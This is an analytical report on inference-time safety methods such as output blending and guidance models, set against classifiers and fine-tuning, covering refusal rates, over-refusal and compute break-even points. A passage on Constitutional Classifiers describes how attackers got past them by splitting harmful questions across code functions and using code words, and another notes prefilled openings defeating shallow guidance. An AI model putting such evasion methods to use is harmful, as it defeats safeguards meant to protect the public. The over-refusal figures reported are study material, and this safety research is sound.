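If all three candidates exceed the limit of 2.5, the program returns the one with the lowest rating instead of retrying. Converting the tokens also restricts the choice of words, since the blend can only pick from the guidance model's top 50. Even a word with a probability close to 1 in the base model is lost if it isn't among them. This probably matters little over six opening tokens.

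The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused by itself and with ALIGNBEAM.

| Test | Kind of prompt | Base model alone | ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful | 17.5 | 94.4 |
| HarmBench, standard | Harmful | 15.0 | 79.6 |
| Sorry-Bench | Harmful | 10.9 | 61.4 |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful, in disguise | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless, but sounds harmful | 11.0 | 22.3 |
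| JailbreakBench, benign part | Harmless | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| XSTest | Mixed | 5.6 | 40.0 |

An answer counted as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the guidance model, only 7.1% of AdvBench answers contained a listed phrase, although a separate classifier found 99.6% of them harmless. With the usual Qwen guide, the classifier found 98.3% harmless, against 52.5% for the base model alone. The base model scores much higher with the classifier than with the phrase list because it often writes incoherent text, which the classifier counts as harmless.

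Refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues treat this as a rise in over-refusal, but 44% of the prompts are harmful and deserve a refusal, so the total doesn't show how many of the new refusals were mistakes. Refusals also at least doubled on OR-Bench-Hard and the benign part of JailbreakBench, which are better evidence of over-refusal because they contain only harmless prompts. Increasing the weight of the guidance model hardly changed the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, which suggests that the over-refusal comes from the guidance model itself.

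ALIGNBEAM did little against WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide a harmful request in several sentences of innocent-looking text. The share of answers the classifier rated safe rose only from 21.5% to 30.1%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the short blend, which ends before the harmful part of the answer begins. The guidance model may also have failed to detect the hidden request. A small guidance model can evidently make a better-aligned model less safe. When they applied ALIGNBEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has safety training, its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak dropped from 62.2% to 52.0%.

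Task accuracy barely changed, falling from 77.0% to 76.6% for a mathematics model on arithmetic and from 13.1% to 12.7% for a medical model on medical questions. But these tests used one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the guidance model, so they don't show how the safer setting affects accuracy. The medical score is also too low to be informative.

### Where ALIGNBEAM's time goes

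With three candidates, answers took 4.9 to 6.6 times as long as with the base model alone. The 6.6 figure, for the mathematics model, looks like a mistake, because the listed times of 25.8 and 5.6 seconds give a ratio of 4.6. The next highest is 6.5, for a finance model. With one candidate, no judge and only three blended tokens, answers took about twice as long as with the base model alone.

Chawla and colleagues attribute about 1% of the running time to choosing the first tokens, 30% to the other blended tokens and 69% to completing the candidates. With Llama-3.1-8B, the whole process takes 5.1 times as long as the base model normally does, so completing the candidates takes 3.5 times as long. That is roughly what three complete answers and a judge should take if they run one after another.

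The 30% share is harder to explain. Five more tokens for each of three candidates make 15 blended steps, which took about 5 seconds, or a third of a second each. The base model needs roughly 0.02 seconds per token if its answers run to the 150-token limit. Running a 3B model alongside it can't explain such a large difference, so most of this time is probably software overhead. The shares don't fit the other timings well either. If five further steps took 30% of the time, 19 steps should slow generation by a factor of more than 9, but Chawla and colleagues measured 5.8.

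The abstract of the conference version of *ALIGNBEAM* describes an order that uses less compute, in which the judge picks a candidate before the base model completes it. If the shares are accurate, completing one candidate instead of three would cut the slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B from 5.1 to about 2.7. The judge would then receive only the first six tokens, which are enough to show a refusal but not whether the answer goes on to comply.

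### Does the judge earn its cost?

Chawla and colleagues also ran ALIGNBEAM on Llama-3.1-8B without the judge. The program still started three candidates but returned the one the blend ranked highest.

| Test | Refusals with the judge, % | Refusals without it, % |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| HarmBench, standard | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| Sorry-Bench | 61.4 | 63.6 |
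| WildJailbreak | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| XSTest | 40.0 | 46.4 |

Removing the judge increased refusals of harmful requests on four of the five tests. The judge therefore doesn't help with the method's main purpose, even though it is the reason the method completes three candidates. Chawla and colleagues conclude from XSTest that the judge mainly reduces over-refusal. The evidence is weak because the difference is 29 prompts, some of which may be harmful ones that the model was right to refuse, and repeating the full method with other random seeds moved the XSTest figure by up to 5.6 points.

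Another experiment also suggests that the increase in refusals comes mainly from blending rather than from the judge. When the program blended only the first token but still completed and judged three candidates, AdvBench refusals rose from 17.5% to 30.4%. Blending three tokens raised them to 92.7%. The judge can't choose a refusal if none of the three candidates is one. When most of them are refusals, the top-ranked candidate is usually safe even without a judge.

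So a single candidate should be nearly as safe as three. Chawla and colleagues estimate that their setting that uses the least compute achieves about 80% of the full safety gain, which is less than these experiments suggest. Even at 80%, adding the other two candidates and the judge more than doubles the running time to gain the remaining 20%.

### Llama Guard and a fixed refusal

A filter can block harmful text instead of choosing between candidates. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, can check either the user's request or the finished answer. If the filter blocks text instead of retrying, total compute is at most 1 + v, because the model never generates a second answer.

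Chawla and colleagues tested it in the same program as ALIGNBEAM, along with a much simpler defence that starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the base model continue. The table gives refusal rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and slowdowns as ranges over several models and tests.

| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmless) | Slowdown |
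|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 2.4–3.2 |
| Llama Guard on requests | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 4.1–6.0 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 | 3.9–5.5 |
| ALIGNBEAM, three candidates | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 4.6–6.6 |

Llama Guard missed far fewer harmful requests but also blocked more harmless ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed request can do. The comparison covers only one setting of each method, and a developer can often make a classifier more or less strict by changing its threshold.

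By a second measure in the same tests, Llama Guard blocked nearly all harmless prompts. That result is probably a scoring error, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with no filter, scored about as badly.

The fixed opening nearly matched ALIGNBEAM without using a second model, but its scores probably make it look better than it is. If every answer begins with a refusal, users who ask harmless questions see one too, so the scoring must have excluded the added words.

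The slowdowns are useful for comparing methods within this program, but not for estimating how much a filter would slow down another system. A fixed opening uses no extra model, so it should take about as long as the base model alone, but it took more than twice as long. For Llama Guard, the program generated three candidates, as it did for proxy-tuning, whereas a real filter on requests has to read only the request, and only once. Checking an 8B model's answer with a filter of the same size, such as Llama-Guard-3-8B, takes about as much computation as writing the answer. But the filter reads all the tokens in one pass, so it adds only about as much delay as generating a few more tokens.

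Chawla and colleagues also list RAIN at 3.8 to 4.4 times in their comparison. They took that range from the RAIN paper, which used larger models and different hardware, so it doesn't show that RAIN is faster than ALIGNBEAM.

### Classifiers in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first filtering system from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The system used smaller language models trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. These filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai.

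Some attackers got round this design by splitting a harmful question into pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and having the model put it back together. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the request filter with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the earlier filter.

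They cut the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier reads everything, and an expensive one reads only what the first finds suspicious. If the cheap check costs c and the expensive one costs 1, and the program passes on a share e of the traffic, then

cost of checking = c + e

In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. The first stage can have many false alarms because it only passes text to the second stage and never refuses it.

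The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed while generating text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost no compute. It passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the compute figure for checking is about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

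| System | Computation, relative to the earlier filter | Share of production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found, per attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 |
| Request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier filter's compute, not of the compute used to run Claude. If the earlier filter still added about 23.7% to Claude's compute, the new one adds roughly 0.8%. This is only an estimate, because the researchers rebuilt the earlier filter for the comparison and used it with a different Claude model.

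The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the original study's 0.38%, but their own version of the earlier filter refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any queries that deserved a refusal, so the rate of false refusals must be somewhat lower.

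The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, about a quarter of the earlier filter's. But attackers found only one such weakness in it, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 5.6 in 198,000, a range that includes the rates of all the other systems. No attacker found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

These rates can't be compared with ALIGNBEAM's. Anthropic's classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary users rarely ask about. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, so any filter will refuse a far larger share of them than of everyday requests.

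The probe takes little compute to run, but it needs training first. Anthropic generated artificial conversations to train its classifiers, then used a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 to label examples for the probe. A probe also works only with the model whose internal numbers it was trained on. An operator with access to a base model's weights could train a probe for it, but would have to train another for each new base model.

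## When is fine-tuning cheaper?

Fine-tuning takes compute once, while blending takes extra compute for every token. Fine-tuning therefore uses less compute overall if a service will generate enough text with the same base model. The amount needed depends mainly on the kind of training that the blend replaces. Within hours, blending can use more extra compute than it would have taken to train a small safety adapter. For a full course of reinforcement learning, a small operator may take years to reach that point.

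### The break-even point in operations

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations again. Fine-tuning a base model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. A guidance model with G parameters that runs at every token adds 2G operations per token. The two costs are equal after

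break-even tokens = 6ND ÷ 2G = 3ND ÷ G

For an 8B base model, a 1B guidance model and 10 million training tokens, fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations and guidance adds 2 billion operations per generated token. The two break even at 240 million generated tokens, or 480,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A service reaches that total in 48 days at 10,000 answers a day, or in about half a day at a million answers a day.

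Ten million tokens is 20,000 training examples of 500 tokens each. Training on 1 billion tokens, or two million such examples, raises the break-even point to 24 billion tokens, or 48 million answers. The smaller service would take 13 years to reach that point and the larger one 48 days.

If nobody has published a suitable guidance model, the operator has to train one. Training a 1B model on the same 10 million tokens takes an eighth of the compute of training the 8B model, which lowers the break-even point only slightly, to 210 million generated tokens. Reusing the guidance model with five base models barely changes the break-even point, because it spreads out only the small amount of compute used for training. Guidance still adds compute for every token each base model generates.

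### What the formula leaves out

The break-even point of 480,000 answers is too high because it leaves out prompt processing and memory use, which both make blending more expensive. The guidance model has to read the prompt, so with a 1,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer it processes 2,000 tokens per answer, which lowers the break-even point to 120,000 answers. It also occupies memory even when idle. On the full server in the earlier estimates, a 1B guidance model cut throughput by 23%, so serving the same number of users would take about 30% more processors, although the model adds only 12.5% to the computation.

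Other omissions understate the compute that fine-tuning needs, including the compute used to generate the training data. If a 70B model generates the 10 million training tokens, that takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about three times as many as the training, and raises the break-even point to about 940 million tokens.

Developers also rarely get a training run right the first time. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the computation behind Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments, failed runs and comparisons of training recipes took 82.2% of all GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). In every stage after pretraining, the share was above 91%. At 91%, a developer spends about 11 GPU-hours in total for each one in the final run, which would raise the break-even point in the example from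 240 million tokens to 2.7 billion. A developer who follows a published recipe avoids much of this, and blending also needs some trial runs, because developers have to test each pair of models.

The formula underestimates compute most for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Morrison and colleagues report that the 32B reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of its own answers. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²¹ operations for this, which would take about 2,500 hours on an H100 (the successor to the A100) at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. Preference training and reinforcement learning together took 96,561 GPU-hours, nearly 40 times as many.

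Most of that time went into generating text. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that used them. The processors assigned to training were idle about 75% of the time.

Smaller projects have the same bottleneck. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes Cantonese reasoning models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. It reports that generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step for the 8B model. The 30B model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and delayed the rest.

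Scoring the answers can take almost no computation or a great deal. In the first stage of the Cantonese project's reinforcement learning, scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. *Thomson* (2026) used language models as judges and reserved 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 processors for them throughout each stage of reinforcement learning.

### The break-even point in GPU-hours

GPU-hours include the waiting and the slow generation that a count of operations misses. The break-even point is then

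serving GPU-hours = training GPU-hours ÷ serving overhead

where the overhead is the extra processor time that blending needs, as a share of the base model's own.

Fei and colleagues use Tülu 3 405B to show how much compute alignment takes. Citing the model's technical report, they put its "RLHF stage" at 11,776 H100 GPU-hours, or 256 GPUs for 46 hours. At NUDGING's 15% overhead, guidance would add that much compute after about 78,500 GPU-hours of serving, which is about 13 months on 8 GPUs or 3.3 days on 1,000.

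The comparison has several problems. The reinforcement learning stage isn't RLHF in the usual sense, because it used verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct, according to Ai2's announcement of the model, *tulu 3 405B* (2025). According to the announcement, this stage also improved the model's mathematics, which a small guidance model is unlikely to do. The stage comes last, after instruction fine-tuning and DPO, so aligning the model from scratch takes more than 11,776 hours.

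The 15% comes from a different pair, a 70B base model with a 7B guidance model. Applying it to a 405B model assumes a guidance model of about 40B. By parameter count, an 8B guidance model with the same lookahead would add only about 3%, and the break-even point would rise to about 390,000 GPU-hours. That is over five years on 8 processors, or 16 days on 1,000. But an 8B model may not guide a 405B model well. When Fei and colleagues used an 8B model to guide Llama 3 70B, the pair did worse at arithmetic than the 8B model alone.

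The only published break-even point among the works considered here is for image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with generating 16 images and keeping the best. One image takes 1.75 seconds, and the best of 16 takes 28.7. The training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to a note by the code's owner, and breaks even after about 267,000 prompts. A newer training method needs about 90 H100 GPU-hours and would break even after about 36,000.

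Fine-tuning makes up for its training compute after so few prompts because the alternative generates 16 images for each one. If the alternative added only 15% to the time per image, it would take about 27 million prompts to make up for the 2,000 GPU-hours of training. Fine-tuning therefore saves compute much sooner when it replaces a method that generates several candidates than when it replaces an efficient blend.

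### What different kinds of training cost

Full preference training updates all of a model's weights and may include reinforcement learning. Supervised safety tuning is simpler because the model only imitates a fixed set of refusals and safe answers. Both preference training and safety tuning can instead use low-rank adapters, like the one SafeDecoding trains.

*Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) reports the compute used to train a 4B model that answers questions about data such as heart recordings. Supervised training with low-rank adapters took 0.67 to 1.5 GPU-hours, depending on the task. Reinforcement learning on all the weights took 92 to 108 GPU-hours. The adapters account for only part of the difference, since supervised training also avoids generating answers.

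The closest recent figure for the compute needed to adjust a model's values comes from *Thomson*, which covers models for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control. It describes one small model, Snowdon-1.1-Small, as a "value re-alignment model". An earlier, larger Snowdon model, which probably had a similar purpose, took 210 GPU-hours to train, compared with 87,842 for the main Thomson model of the same size class.

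The table applies the 15% overhead to these runs and to Olmo 3. It counts only final runs and treats all processors as equal, although a B200 is much faster than an H100.

| Training | GPU-hours | Serving GPU-hours to break even | Time on 8 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter, 4B model | 1.5 | 10 | 75 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, same 4B model | 108 | 720 | 4 days |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 210 | 1,400 | 7 days |
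| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 27,800 | 5 months |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 47,500 | 8 months |
| Tülu 3 405B, last stage | 11,776 | 78,500 | 13 months |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | 644,000 | 9 years |

The GPU-hour figures for Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, exclude an earlier round of supervised training that it shares with the Think version, so the total compute is higher. The 32B Instruct model has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B one but took less than twice as many GPU-hours, so model size alone is a poor guide to how much compute alignment takes.

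The training stage that uses the most compute also varies between projects. For the Cantonese models, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, plus 775 for failed attempts, while further pretraining, supervised training and preference training together took 327. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a model for Indian languages took about 17,205 GPU-hours of supervised training and only 763 for the final reinforcement learning run. Its figures exclude discarded runs, retries and comparisons between recipes.

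Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute even for small models. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that repeating DeepSeek's R1 training on a 1.5B model would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours. The aligned 1.5B model in their own experiments took 3,800. Developers who want to compare blending with training therefore need to estimate the compute for their own training recipe.

Very cheap training can also give poor results, as with SafeDecoding's safety model, which was too cautious to use alone.

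### What a trained model costs to run

A low-rank adapter needn't slow the model down. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights. The adapter learns a change to this matrix as the product of two smaller ones, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. After training, the developer can multiply the two smaller matrices together, add the result to the original weights and discard the adapter. The model then has the same size and speed as before. For this reason, the original and trained models in the image experiments both took 1.75 seconds per image.

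Adapters save more memory than computation during training. The program still has to run the whole model forwards and pass the errors back through its layers. It skips only calculating changes to the original weights, which saves about a third of the operations. In the first example, that lowers the break-even point from 240 million tokens to 160 million.

Some training also adds computation at inference time. Developers can train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. If the model writes 100 tokens of safety reasoning before a 500-token answer, it generates 20% more tokens. Running a 1B guidance model alongside an 8B model at every token adds 12.5% to the computation, about as much as 62 tokens of reasoning would add to that answer. For a model that already writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, another 100 would add only 2%.

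These are illustrations, not measurements. Published figures usually give the total length of a model's reasoning, without a separate figure for the part about safety. For example, the average of over 10,000 tokens for Olmo 3 Think covers all kinds of reasoning during training.

Training can also reduce the computation needed to run a model. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B reasoning model to imitate a blend and then repeated the procedure, its answers to three sets of mathematics problems became 55% shorter. Accuracy was 81.4% on MATH-500, compared with 80.2% for the original model, and 29.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30%. A further repetition cut the AIME score to 14.6%. Before that last repetition, the shorter answers took less computation, so the training could eventually save more computation than it used, even compared with running the original model alone. This does not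 count the computation spent on the aligned model in the blend.

### How long each option lasts

Before the developer replaces the base model, fine-tuning has to save as much compute as it used. A GPU that runs continuously for six months provides about 4,380 GPU-hours. If blending adds a 15% overhead, an operator with 11 GPUs would recover the compute used in the final training run of Olmo 3 32B Instruct in that time. The last stage of Tülu 3 405B would need 18 GPUs, and Olmo 3 Think would need 147. If the developers also had to find their own training recipe, and this multiplied the compute by 11, the 32B Instruct model would need about 120.

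A company also has to repeat alignment for each new base model. It could blend the new model with an existing guidance model for the first weeks, then switch to a fine-tuned version once that is ready.

Further training can also weaken a model's safety training, even if the new examples are harmless. Chawla and colleagues cite research in which as few as 100 harmless examples substantially reduced refusals. Kadadekar also cites evidence that a small set of ordinary task examples can have this effect. A company that adapts an aligned model to its own field therefore has to retest the model's safety and may have to repeat the safety training.

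Chawla and colleagues present their specialist models as examples of such erosion, but their main results don't establish it. The medical model refused 40% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the finance model 30% and the mathematics model 11%. Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no alignment training, refused 17.5%. They also list the medical and finance models as base models, so these may have had little safety training to lose. Showing erosion would require testing each model before and after its specialist training.

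*ALIGNBEAM* raised the specialist models' low refusal rates to between 81% and 95% without retraining the models. But on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the finance model's refusal rate fell from 43% to 33%.

Blending is only safe if the operator applies it correctly to every request. If the small guidance model fails to load, or an update breaks the match between the two vocabularies, users may get answers from the unaligned base model. The software can prevent this by returning no answer when guidance is missing, but then an outage of the guidance model also stops the large model. A fine-tuned model doesn't depend on a second model, and every copy includes the safety training.

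Anyone who holds the base model's weights can also run it without the blend. Removing safety training from a fine-tuned model takes some effort, though perhaps not much, given that the adapter in the table took 1.5 GPU-hours to train. If a developer releases the weights publicly, blending offers no protection against deliberate misuse and fine-tuning offers weak protection, though fine-tuning does protect ordinary users who run the downloaded model unchanged. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can't remove either safeguard in this way.

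### How deep does safety training go?

One explanation for this erosion is shallow alignment, the idea that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a model has learned little more than to open with a refusal, further training can undo its safety by changing only those tokens. The same idea would explain why blending outputs for only the first few tokens can work.

*ALIGNBEAM* provides some evidence that blending only the first few tokens can be enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, most of the increase in refusals came from the first three blended tokens, and blending more than six added only about 4 percentage points on HarmBench and AdvBench combined. But counting refusals by standard phrases favours methods that change the opening, whether or not the rest of the answer is safe. The mathematics model also needed 20 blended tokens.

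Some of the gain also came from searching over several candidates rather than from the guidance model's alignment. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the guidance model with its unaligned version, the search still raised the refusal rate by roughly 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the test. The aligned version added about 25 more points. A base model may have picked up refusals from its training text, and the search can find them.

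If guiding only the first six tokens is enough, blending adds much less compute. With a 50-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a guidance model that runs throughout processes 550 tokens, while one that stops after six processes 56. In the example with 10 million training tokens, this raises the break-even point from about 440,000 answers to 4.3 million. The saving is smaller with long prompts because the guidance model still has to process them. The model also still takes up memory.

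Guiding only the start of an answer fails, however, when an attacker supplies the opening words. In the earlier tests of such attacks, SafeDecoding hardly helped Llama 2 7B, while fine-tuning the model to return to a refusal worked about as well as guiding the whole answer. Shallow alignment is therefore a weakness of common training methods rather than an unavoidable limit of fine-tuning.

### Does safety training make a model less capable?

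Safety training can lower a model's scores on other tasks. Kadadekar cites a study that found a "safety tax" in reasoning models, whose scores on reasoning tests fell after safety training. Instruction training can have a similar effect. In tests by Fei and colleagues, the 7B OLMo base model solved 18.8% of GSM8K problems and its aligned version solved 14.1%. The base model solved 24.2% when a 1B model guided it.

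Other training makes models more capable. Zhu and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with DPO on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. All four then scored higher on MT-Bench for both first and follow-up answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the follow-up score rose from 7.01 to 7.80. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3 scored 8 to 13 points higher on instruction following and 5 to 6 points higher on complex reasoning with reinforcement learning than with DPO alone.

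The loss therefore depends on the training data and method. A developer who trains a model only on refusals is more likely to damage it than one who mixes in mathematics, programming and ordinary questions. Blending can also cause losses, as Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding did when it lowered arithmetic scores. But an operator can turn a blend down or off for requests that don't need it, while a fine-tuned model keeps its losses until someone trains it again.

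### What developers use in production

In 2025 and 2026 documents, no major developer appears to report using output blending as a production safeguard. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 documents describe alignment through training. Anthropic adds classifiers that screen what the model writes without changing its next-token probabilities.

Software for running two models together is already common because the main serving programs support speculative decoding, which operators use to speed up generation rather than to align the output.

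Large developers have little financial reason to blend model outputs. They own the weights, so they can fine-tune their models directly, and they serve enough users to recoup the cost of training quickly. Some may still use blending without saying so, since companies don't publish every detail of their systems. Blending is more attractive to operators who have little traffic or change base models often.
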